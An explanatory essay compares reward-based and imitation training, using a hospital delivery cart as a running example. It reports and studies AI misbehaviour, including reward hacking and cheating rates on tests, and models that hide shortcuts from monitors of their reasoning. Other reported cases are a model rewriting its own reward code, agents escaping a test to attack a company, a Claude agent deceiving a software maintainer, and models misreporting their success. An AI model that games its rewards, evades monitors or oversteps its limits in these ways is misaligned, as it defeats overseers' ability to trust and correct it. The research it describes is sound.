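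Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this on a language model that wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. The model received one reward for valid, correct tests and another for code that passed them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct tests that all had the same answer, which made them trivial to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but wrote better programs.

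The ordinary model in this experiment also got a reward at each step. It went wrong because training credited the first step with the reward from the second, which encouraged the model to write easy tests. Adding scores for intermediate steps does not remove this incentive if the developer still trains on their total.

MONA does not help when a single action earns an undeserved reward, as when a chatbot agrees with a user's mistaken belief. The system also has an incentive to make an action look useful to the overseer. Unwanted plans can return if overseers base their approval on the results they have seen. For example, a supervisor who began to approve of wedged doors after noticing the quick deliveries would teach the cart the plan that MONA was meant to block.

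### Feedback in 2026

Leading developers seldom publish their full training methods, so the mix of feedback each company uses is uncertain. Public accounts suggest that they train agents mainly on results and add penalties for some kinds of conduct. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses this kind of training, in which an agent gets a reward for accomplishing its mission and a penalty when an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation. DeepSeek's recipes also combine checks of the answer with written criteria.

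A penalty like this can apply only to steps the monitor detects. A 4-minute penalty kept the cart from using the fire door when the hospital detected every use. If a camera catches only one use in ten, the expected penalty is 0.4 minutes, and the fire door scores −3.4 on average, still better than the lobby's −4. The penalty would have to exceed 10 minutes for the lobby to score better. Baum argues that further training can also make an agent better at evading the monitor, and therefore less safe.

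Judging the reasoning that a model writes before it acts carries a risk, though developers might hope it would catch violations earlier. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), on one of the company's leading models, describes an example. In a small training run, separate from any released model, a penalty for taking shortcuts, a form of reward hacking, was also applied by mistake to the written reasoning.

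A passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) reports that terms related to openly discussing shortcuts appeared 61% less often in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46.

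In a comparable run where the process that gave the rewards had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The penalty is therefore probably why the model stopped mentioning them, though the evidence comes from a single small run. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

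The accident weakens the hope that models can't game a supervisor who judges their process. Uesato and colleagues had warned that written reasoning need not match the reasoning inside the network, and Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reported that such reasoning often leaves out what the model relied on. A supervisor who marks down a model for writing that it plans to take a shortcut is judging a description rather than an action, such as a cart entering the lobby, so the model can drop the description and still take the shortcut.

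### A rule from the study of organisations

Managers and armies had to choose between judging work and judging results long before anyone trained a machine. Some armies command by stating an intent and leaving the means to subordinates. William Ouchi's *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (1979) bases the choice on whether managers understand how the work produces its result and whether they can measure that result. Managers who understand the process can control behaviour, those who can measure the result can control output, and those who can do both can use either method. If managers can do neither, Ouchi thought, an organisation has to rely on selecting people who share its values and strengthening those values.

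Kathleen Eisenhardt's *Control: Organizational and Economic Approaches* (1985) added costs and risk to the comparison. Paying for behaviour makes sense when an employer can specify in advance how to do a task and see whether the worker does it that way. Paying for results saves the employer from watching, but the worker loses pay when bad luck hurts the results. Eisenhardt tested these ideas on shops, which can pay their sales staff a salary or a commission.

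Uesato and colleagues recommend a similar rule for machines, which is to use outcome-based feedback when a reliable and complete measure of the result is available and process-based feedback otherwise. Ouchi's rule adds that people must understand the process to judge it, which they may not do even when they lack a good measure of the result. The table compares his two conditions with the experiments.

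| Task | Do people understand the steps? | Can they measure what they want? | What worked better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winning at Go | Only partly | Yes | Judging results |
| Right answers in school mathematics | Yes | Yes | Little difference in accuracy, but judging results was cheaper |
| Sound working in school mathematics | Yes | Not from the answer alone | Judging steps, or using a reward model that had learned to |
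| Right answers in competition mathematics | Yes | Yes | Judging steps, given enough labels |
| Writing a program and its tests | Yes | No, because the model writes the tests | Approving each step in advance |

Ouchi's rule works well overall. It is least helpful for competition mathematics, where both of its conditions are met and judging steps still worked clearly better than judging results. Ouchi wrote about what managers can judge, whereas Lightman and colleagues' result depends on how much a learner learns from each judgement.

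Google's accident adds the condition that the steps being judged must be the ones that produced the result. Managers of porters can usually take this for granted, because a porter's walk down the corridor is the work itself. With a model, understanding every sentence of its reasoning is of little use if those sentences didn't produce the result.

### Whether human understanding sets a limit

If people have to approve each step, a system may never learn anything that they would not have thought of. Farquhar and colleagues accept much of this objection. They note that no human overseer could have predicted the value of AlphaGo's move 37, and that a system trained with MONA will miss strategies people can't understand, whether excellent or harmful. In early 2025, they advised against using MONA on the systems of the day because they thought the risks were still too small to justify the loss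 of performance.

Uesato and colleagues give the example of computer chip layout. A developer can train a system to lay out chips by measuring the power and area that each design uses. To judge the steps, the developer would need experts who knew chip layout in detail, and the system might learn little beyond their habits.

A judge can assess work without being able to do it. Lightman and colleagues' reward model regularly picked out correct solutions that the language model found in only a few attempts out of a hundred. Overseers can also take their time and get help. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that approval could come from prediction markets or whole research projects, since training does not need a verdict within seconds. They think a system trained this way could still be far more capable than people.

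How much judging each step limits a machine seems to depend on whether someone can check a step separately from the result. A line in a proof either follows from the earlier lines or doesn't, so a mathematician can check a proof they could never have found, and a new proof can consist entirely of ordinary lines. But the merit of a move in Go depends on the rest of the game, so an overseer who cannot foresee the game will reject a brilliant move along with the blunders.

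People can judge many of the things they care about in how a machine does a task one step at a time, much as they can check a line of a proof. A supervisor watching a hospital's delivery cart can see that the lobby is full of visitors, or that the fire door is open, without knowing the best route to the laboratory. The hospital could judge the cart's steps on those points alone and use delivery times to judge the rest of the route.

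## What goes wrong when only the result is rewarded?

If a hospital rewarded its cart only for fast deliveries, the cart would soon start using the fire door. Critics of rewarding only results make three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that a machine may earn its reward by means that nobody wanted. The second is that it may learn a goal that matched the reward during training but differs from it elsewhere. The third is that people may not have given it a goal at all, because a reward changes what a machine does without necessarily becoming something the machine seeks. These problems need different remedies. A better measure of success would keep the cart away from the fire door, but it wouldn't correct a cart that had learned the wrong destination.

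### Misstated purposes

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, gave an early warning about misstated purposes in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). If people use a machine that learns, and that acts too fast for them to interfere once it has started, he wrote, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". One of his examples was a machine that learns to win war games. If the scoring doesn't match what the country wants, the machine could win on points while sacrificing everything the country cares about, even its survival.

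The computer scientist Stuart Russell compared the problem in *Human Compatible* (2019) to the story of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat. In 2014, Russell had given a mathematical reason to expect such results. If a score depends on only some features of a situation, the plan with the best score will often push the other features to extremes, including ones that people care about. If the cart could set its own speed and its reward depended only on minutes, the highest-scoring policy would be to drive as fast as the motors allow, even with people in the corridor.

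Wiener worried about people giving a misstated purpose to a machine they cannot stop in time. Russell concentrates on the purpose and proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want and treat human behaviour as evidence of it.

### Unwanted means in practice

OpenAI's December 2016 post *Faulty reward functions in the wild* describes a well-known early case of reward hacking in a boat-racing game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course and none for finishing. The trained boat circled in a lagoon and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

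A boat going in circles is a problem only within its own game. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether cheating in training affects how a model behaves elsewhere. They first trained a model on documents describing ways to cheat at coding tasks, such as making a program exit before its tests can fail. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing ones they knew a model could cheat at.

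The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to passing code checks. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Safety training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

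One effective remedy was telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared, much as training on insecure code did not cause wider misbehaviour in Betley and colleagues' experiments when the code had an innocent purpose. The reward and the cheating were the same with and without this instruction, so what the model learned depended not only on the reward but also on whether cheating counted as misconduct. The experiment is a poor guide to how often this happens by itself, because the documents described ways to cheat that the model might not have found on its own.

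Cheating by released models is now also measured outside the companies that make them. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

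| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table mean little. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the top and the bottom is far too large for noise to explain. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though Faisal reports that it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

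The tracker cannot show how much of the cheating comes from reinforcement learning. Gray Swan tests finished models, which probably all learned from both examples and rewards, and their developers keep most of the training methods private. One of Google's models cheats nearly eight times as often as another, so the use of reinforcement learning can't be the whole explanation. The quality of the rewards, the choice of training tasks and any later correction could all matter. To separate the effects of the two methods, somebody would have to train copies of one model on the same tasks, some by imitation and some by reward, and compare how often they cheat.

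Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute had also found cheating in earlier tests of five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* explains that the models had to find hidden strings of text in simulated computer systems, and that each task had clear rules and an intended route to the solution. The models used shortcuts, workarounds and actions that the rules explicitly prohibited, so a vague request does not explain the cheating on these tasks.

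Cheating is hard to count because the people or language models looking for it can miss cases. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm each case it reported of an agent looking up information it was not meant to have, but warned that its search could have missed others. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) planted opportunities to cheat in the tasks so that a program could detect when an agent took one. The same tasks can show whether a warning in the instructions also prevents cheats it doesn't describe.

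### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton called this method a temporary fix, because it gives a system an incentive to get a high score and doesn't teach it to help people. As systems become more complex, they are learning to game the grading.

Christiano's example was a Claude agent in one of the UK institute's evaluations. People had set the agent a challenge, and to complete it, the agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. It then hid the evidence and used a false identity to persuade the person who maintained the software that the code was reasonable.

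*Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", meaning that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge and people would be unable to stop them. He put the chance at about even if development continues as fast as possible. In an interview that month, summarised in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said that fixing reward hacks and building better graders would help for the next few generations of models. But he thought no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person.

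The argument about scores supports only the part of this forecast that says capable systems will do things their developers didn't want. Whether they could take over also depends on how soon they surpass people and whether anyone slows their development. Christiano's timescale is short because he thinks they could surpass people soon and that nobody might slow their development.

### Learning a different goal

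Even a reward that captures exactly what people want can produce a machine that pursues something else. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this. The best-known uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any. A program generated the levels, so the agent couldn't succeed by memorising a few of them.

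During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. Langosco and colleagues then moved it to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it used this ability for a different goal, generally ignoring the coin and carrying on to the end.

The hospital could make the same mistake. Suppose it rewards the cart for reaching the laboratory, which is in the basement throughout training, and later moves the laboratory upstairs. "Go to the laboratory" and "go to that room in the basement" earned the same reward on every training trip, so the cart could not have learned from its rewards which one the hospital meant. After the move, it may still drive without error to the old room in the basement.

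Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation if the reward in the new situation is low and the behaviour still looks directed at a goal. To make the second condition precise, they compare two probabilities for the path τ that the machine takes:

p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

The left side is the probability of the path averaged over machines that pursue various goals, and the right side is the same probability averaged over policies that pursue none. The inequality has to hold on average over the machine's paths. A cart that bumps into walls after the move fails the test because its behaviour fits no particular goal. It lacks ability, which is usually easier to notice and less dangerous.

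The path also provides evidence about which goal the machine learned. The probability of a goal R, given the path, is proportional to

p_agent(τ | R) × (the prior probability of R)

A cart seeking the basement room might go there on 95% of trips, and a cart seeking the laboratory on 5%. One trip to the basement would then multiply the odds that the cart is seeking the basement room rather than the laboratory by 19, and two independent trips would multiply them by 361. But this calculation compares only goals that somebody has thought of. The CoinRun agent, for example, might have been heading for the wall at the end of each level. Langosco and colleagues found in further experiments that moving right explained its actions better than heading for the wall.

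They also found that the system had no single goal in place of the coin. The part that chose actions had learned to move right, while the part that predicted future reward, the value function, had learned to assign a high value to a location. A trained network may therefore not have a single goal.

In another of their games, the agent had to collect keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. Chests outnumbered keys by two to one in training. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent often collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless. In effect, the agent had come to treat collecting keys as a goal rather than a means. Langosco and colleagues expect such substitutes to be common because they are often easier to learn than the intended goal and occur more often. They compare this to human evolution, which selected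 people for having descendants, though people care more about food and love.

Varying the training levels helps. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels, the agent pursued it much more reliably. An agent that always went right would have lost at most 0.2 points per level on average by missing those coins, so a small difference in reward was enough to change its behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could also handle coins placed anywhere in the level.

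But designers have to know which features to vary. In a maze game, an agent trained to reach a yellow line later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. Both choices were consistent with its training, in which the goal had always been both yellow and a line. *CoinRun* (2023) instead let an agent keep learning in levels where the coin was elsewhere, without any information about rewards there, and the agent learned to pursue the coin. People still have to let the agent experience the new situations before relying on it.

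### Whether reward is a goal

In the usual reinforcement learning algorithms, a reward is a number that strengthens or weakens whatever computations led to the action. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that nothing in this process automatically gives the machine the aim of getting more reward. He was disputing the view, often repeated, that reinforcement learning tells a machine its goal.

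In the cart's update rule, the reward R appears only in the term α(R − R̄), which changes the cart's preference for each route. After training, the cart chooses routes using only these preferences, so it would keep using the fire door even if the hospital deleted the program that calculates rewards.

Suppose the cart can also stop the timer on its trips, so that a delivery scores 0. A cart that sought reward and understood the timer would stop it straight away. Turner's account gives no reason to expect this from a cart that had never stopped the timer in training. If a cart that used the fire door on nearly every trip and averaged −3 stopped the timer once by accident, one update with α = 0.1 would multiply the odds of stopping the timer, relative to using the fire door, by about 1.8. Cheating could then become a habit, but only because the cart had first done it by accident.

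Turner did not claim that a machine could never seek reward, and his argument fits some designs better than others. A program that predicts the reward of each plan and carries out the one with the highest prediction does seek predicted reward, because its designers built it to.

*Goal Misgeneralization* describes an experiment that supports him. An agent earned points for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, and during training it could follow an expert partner that knew the order. The researchers then gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent kept following even though it could observe that it was losing points, because it had learned to follow a partner rather than to seek reward.

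Turner's account also suggests a way to remove bad habits. Penalties for reward hacking can teach a model to evade the monitor. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026), which Turner co-wrote, describes an alternative. When the monitor flags an attempted hack, the resulting training update changes only a designated set of the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. Engineers remove that set after training. This prevented even some hacks that the monitor couldn't detect, while the model still learned the intended task. The experiments used only small models and simple monitors.

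Language models can find ways to game a reward without first stumbling on them by trial and error, because they have read about scores, tests and graders and can reason about them. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game, then gave it access to the code that calculated its own reward. The model had never practised changing that code, but it did so in 45 of 32,768 trials (about 0.14%), and in seven of those it also tried to hide the change.

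A larger case came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped from their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. Since this was a test, the agents may have treated a high score as their assigned task, which is different from seeking the reward used in training. Either way, they were reasoning about how a program would grade them. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano described the same tendency in his lectures, where he said that systems can notice a test and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants.

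CoinRun helps explain why a model might learn this. A substitute goal can survive training if it earns as much reward as the intended one in every training situation. The goal "do whatever the grader will score highly" earns at least as much on every task, including those where the grader is wrong and honest work would score less. Unlike a cart with three preferences, a language model can represent a grader, so training might give it this goal.

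Baum also argues that if breaking a safety rule earns more reward on average than following it, even after penalties, training can lead a model to treat the rule as an obstacle instead of as evidence of what people want. Separate training in good conduct may not correct this, because a model that can tell the two kinds of training apart could learn to follow the rules only during the conduct training. The same incentives can favour motivated reasoning, in which the model finds reasons for whatever earns reward, even if nobody scores the reasoning. This is an analysis of incentives, so it doesn't show how often real models learn these habits.

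Turner's position seems to conflict with the reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. Sutton's hypothesis is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. If this is right, designers can express any goal as a reward, and it makes sense to call a reward a statement of a goal.

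The hypothesis holds only under some conditions. Suppose the hospital wants the cart to come back by the route it went out on, whichever that was. Let c and l be the rewards for returning by the corridor and by the lobby. If the cart went out by the corridor, c must be greater than l. If it went out by the lobby, l must be greater than c. No pair of numbers meets both requirements. The problem disappears if the cart's situation includes a record of how it went out, because the reward can then depend on that record. Abel and colleagues proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that some tasks can't be expressed by a reward that depends only on the current situation and action.

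But Sutton's reward hypothesis is about whether a reward can express what people want, while Turner's argument is about what a machine learns from that reward. In CoinRun, the reward expressed the designers' goal perfectly, yet the agent learned something else. "Told the goal" is therefore a fair description of what designers put into the training algorithm, but it is misleading about what the finished machine pursues.

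### Whether copying people avoids the trouble

In its post on the boat race, OpenAI suggested learning from demonstrations as one remedy, since most human players try to finish the course. This would probably have worked, because training a policy to copy people would not teach it to circle in a lagoon if nobody did so in the recordings.

Copying doesn't remove bad means already in the examples, as the porters' one trip through the fire door shows. Uesato and colleagues allowed for this in their experiments on school mathematics, where models trained on their own solutions if the final answer was correct. When a model began with only five worked examples, the researchers did not reuse solutions from early rounds of training, because many contained faulty working that later versions of the model would have imitated.

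A copier can also learn the wrong goal. If somebody recorded an expert playing CoinRun only on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, every label would fit both "get the coin" and "go right", just as every reward did. Langosco and colleagues compare goal misgeneralisation to a problem in supervised learning, where a model relies on a feature that only happens to match the labels, as the cart might with Tuesdays. *Goal Misgeneralization* gives an example from a language model that learned from worked examples in its instructions, with no reward for the task. The model had to work out sums such as x + y − 1 by first asking the user for the unknown values. Every example contained at least one unknown. When given a sum with none, the model often asked a needless question, such as what the value of 6 was.

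Another reason to expect copying to produce goals is that people act for purposes, and knowing those purposes makes a record of their actions across many situations easier to predict. If the record showed porters going round beds, floods and locked doors, always ending at the laboratory, "get to the laboratory" would explain it better than a long list of turns. A network that learned this goal could find its way round an obstacle that no porter had met, as the hospital would hope, but it might also use a route that no porter would have taken. The purposes people reveal in text include revenge and fraud, so a language model can learn to reproduce those too.

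Even so, reward training can make a bad habit more common when the habit raises the reward. Plain copying can preserve a bad habit, such as the porters' lapse with the fire door, but its loss function doesn't favor the habit for getting results.

### Open means and poor measures

The cart can hack its reward only if the reward is a poor measure and the cart has some freedom over the means. A reward based on minutes does no harm if the corridor is the only route the cart can take. The hospital can also let the cart choose any route if the reward gives the right weight to visitors and open doors, just as AlphaGo Zero's designers could let the program choose any legal move.

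User complaints weakly suggest that AI agents cause more trouble in practice by taking liberties than by gaming measures. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* contains 3,607 complaints about AI agents, mostly coding tools, gathered from public websites. A language model classified 43.4% of them as overeagerness and 6.0% as reward hacking. That ratio of about seven to one supports the comparison only if overeagerness means doing more than the user wanted.

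The ratio probably exaggerates the difference. Nobody verified the reports, and users are more likely to notice a deleted folder than a test that passes for the wrong reason. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions rather than relying on user complaints, and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of them. A poor measure may cause the overeagerness too, if training rewarded agents for finishing tasks and ignored the side effects.

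The poor measure seems the more basic cause of reward hacking, since it determines which of the available means earns the most reward. The machine's freedom over the means determines how bad that one can be. Goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun had a different cause, which was that the training situations were too alike. The measure was correct, and restricting the agent's moves would not have taught it to pursue the coin.

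How well a measure works also depends on which means the machine can use. Minutes are a good way to choose between two corridors that the hospital is happy for the cart to use. They became a poor measure when the cart could reach the fire door, and would become a worse one if the cart learned to stop the timer. A reward that worked well for one machine can therefore fail for a more capable one.

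## Does the training method settle how far people can oversee a machine in use?

A cart with a bad habit does no harm if a porter sees it heading for the fire door and stops it. The chance of that might seem to depend on how the cart learned. A porter knows roughly what to expect from a cart that copies porters, but one that learned by trial and error may do something nobody has seen before, and its behavior may change by next week if it is still learning.

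The best-known argument along these lines is in Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). It starts from the principle that people are responsible for something only if they controlled it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could choose what to do. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the user through an operating manual that describes what the machine will do. People who burn their house down with a candle are to blame for the fire, but the manufacturer is to blame if the candle explodes.

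### Losing control in stages

Matthias thinks programmers have gradually lost this kind of control. In a conventional program, the programmer writes every line and can explain it, so any error is the programmer's. In an expert system, which draws conclusions from a store of facts and rules, the software works out the order of the steps, but people can still read and correct the rules. A neural network contains no list of what it has learned, so people have to give it test cases and watch what it does.

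On this account, reinforcement learning weakens even that check because it removes the distinction between training and use. The system keeps experimenting while it works, so test results go out of date, and the designers have to permit errors because the system learns from them.

Matthias gives the example of a 90-floor office tower with 16 lifts that learn where people are waiting. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, idle lifts should learn to wait there, and afterwards they should learn to stop doing so. If the lifts strand an executive for half an hour, the missed meeting could cost a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have foreseen this, because the lifts had changed their own settings since leaving the factory, and nobody in the building chose it. Matthias concludes that nobody can fairly be blamed. He calls this the responsibility gap and thinks society will have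 to face it, because giving up such machines isn't realistic.

Test results are a less reliable guide to what a machine will do if it keeps learning in use. Suppose engineers watch a hospital's robotic cart make 1,000 trips and it never uses the fire door. If its policy is fixed, they can be 95% confident that it uses the door on fewer than about 0.3% of trips. If the cart is still learning, that figure may no longer apply, because even a single trip can change how likely it is to use the door.

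The same problem affects language models. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) identifies loss of certification, rather than computing time, as the main drawback of letting a model learn while in use. A model's benchmark results, security reviews and outside approvals all refer to one exact set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Once the weights change, these documents no longer describe the model in use.

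### Which machines still learn in use

Most machines trained by reward stop learning before people start to use them. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this usual practice "train-then-fix". AlphaGo was not learning while it played Lee Sedol. Engineers also kept policies unchanged while using them to steer balloons in the stratosphere and control the plasma in an experimental fusion reactor. For these machines, the line between training and use is as clear as it is for an image classifier.

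Some systems, however, keep learning while in use. In 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft introduced one that matches drivers with passengers and updates itself from the results. Behdin and colleagues describe it as the first documented system of its kind to do so. Lyft ran extensive experiments before using it everywhere, and its developers admitted that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult."

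The software company Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on its users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns the reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights, tests the new version and releases it if it is not noticeably worse. Each version stays the same until the next replaces it, so training and use remain separate, but the version in use can change several times a day. At full pace, Cursor would release about 1,750 versions a year, far too many for people to examine each one closely.

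Composer also learned bad habits from live use. On tasks it was likely to fail, it learned to issue a broken command, because Cursor discarded examples with broken commands and so never penalised them. It learned to ask the user a question instead of making a risky edit, because it could not lose points for code it hadn't written. Overseers usually want a model to ask first, so this second habit is hard to recognise in any one conversation. Cursor's staff found it by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and changed the reward.

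Robots are beginning to learn while in use too. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, cite RECAP, a method in which a robot's policy learns from its experience in use and from experts' corrections. They point out a risk that Cursor doesn't face: engineers can restore a robot's earlier software but not an object the robot has broken.

Learning in use doesn't require a reward, either. If the hospital retrained its cart every night on the porters' latest trips, the cart would learn only by imitation, but its behaviour could still change after the engineers had tested it. Matthias's argument is therefore about machines that are still learning, and engineers can use either method to build a machine that keeps learning in use or one that doesn't.

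Behdin and colleagues argue that fixing the policy only postpones the problem, because the world and people's goals keep changing. A cart that passed its tests in March may work badly in June, after the hospital has opened a new ward. They conclude that systems which still receive a reward in use should never stop learning. That may be right for performance, but a hospital that followed the advice would also have to test its cart continually.

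### Whether blame requires prediction

The responsibility gap also depends on the idea that people can answer for a machine only if they could have predicted what it did. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think this is too narrow. They distinguish blame for a wrong from three other kinds of responsibility: explaining one's actions to other people, explaining public decisions to citizens, and taking care in advance to prevent harm. In their view, Matthias deals only with blame.

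Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also deny that learning machines created the gap. Large organisations have long done harm that no single member could have foreseen or prevented, which scholars call the problem of many hands. Automated cars add to this problem because a crash may involve the driver, the manufacturer, a software supplier, another company that did the machine learning, the drivers whose trips supplied the data, and the agencies that set standards and issue licences. Each may have a legitimate excuse. They accept that machine learning makes the problem worse, because it is hard to see why such a system did what it did.

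Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without proper warnings. He treats this as a separate point, but it seems more important than that. Hospital staff can know that a cart rewarded for speed will tend to find quick routes without predicting any particular trip. If managers let it run near an unguarded fire door, they can be held responsible for that decision.

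His account of why people sometimes cannot supervise a machine doesn't depend on training either. He writes that supervision fails when the machine has better information than the operator or works too fast, and his examples include flight control by radar and the computers that run nuclear power plants. A program that somebody wrote line by line can also be too fast for people to supervise.

### Who has the last word

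People can direct a machine separately through training, instructions and oversight, so it helps to describe oversight on its own scale. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised the most familiar scale in a 1978 report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. Its ten levels of automation are shown here for the hospital's cart.

| Level | What the cart does |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Gives no help, so a person chooses the route and drives |
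| 2 | Lists every route |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one route |
| 5 | Takes the suggested route if a person approves |
| 6 | Takes the route unless a person objects within a set time |
| 7 | Takes a route and always tells a person afterwards |
| 8 | Takes a route and tells a person only if asked |
| 9 | Takes a route and tells a person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores people |

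Engineers could move the cart from level 5 to level 6 in an afternoon without retraining it, but the change would make a large difference in practice. Suppose the porter is away from the screen for one trip in ten. At level 5, the samples from those trips stay on the ward. At level 6, the cart takes the route it has chosen, even if that route goes through the fire door, because nobody is there to object.

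A machine can also be at different levels for different parts of a job. In 2000, Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens applied the scale separately to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The hospital's camera system might identify beds and visitors without help, while a porter approves every route.

People who write standards often use a shorter scale. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) sets out three arrangements. A human in the loop influences most or all of the machine's decisions, a human on the loop supervises but does not usually have to intervene, and a human out of the loop rarely watches or intervenes. The paper grades supervision separately from the system's capabilities, which include whether it can learn during operation. Neither scale includes how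 the system was trained.

Real systems exist for every combination of the two training methods with the two extremes of authority.

| | A person approves each action | No person approves the action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised learning | Gmail's Smart Compose, which suggests the rest of a sentence and adds it only if the writer accepts | An image classifier that diagnoses lung cancer where no senior pathologist is available |
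| Reinforcement learning | Cursor Tab, which suggests changes to code and makes them only if the programmer accepts | The controller for a fusion reactor's plasma, which adjusts magnets thousands of times a second |

Another of Matthias's examples, the cancer classifier, looks for cancer cells in microscope images of biopsies. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss any, which meant accepting more false alarms. It is meant for places, such as poor rural areas, that have no expert to check its results. A patient could therefore begin treatment based on the output of a machine that learned entirely from examples. The lack of supervision came from a shortage of pathologists, not from how the machine was trained.

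Cursor Tab is the opposite case. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain that it predicts a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day and is trained by reinforcement learning on which suggestions people accept. A suggestion changes nothing until the programmer presses a key, even though Cursor Tab keeps learning from its users and so, by Matthias's account, should be among the hardest machines to control.

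Training method and closeness of supervision can still be correlated in practice. Developers often use rewards for long or fast tasks, where nobody can supply the right action at each step, and asking for approval at each step is also most burdensome in those tasks. People could therefore supervise reward-trained machines less closely because of the tasks those machines do, not because of how they were trained.

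Approval also gives people control only as far as they understand what the machine proposes. A programmer can read a two-line suggestion before accepting it, but a porter who sees only "Route 3?" will probably say yes. This problem is growing, since the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that leading AI models are becoming harder to monitor.

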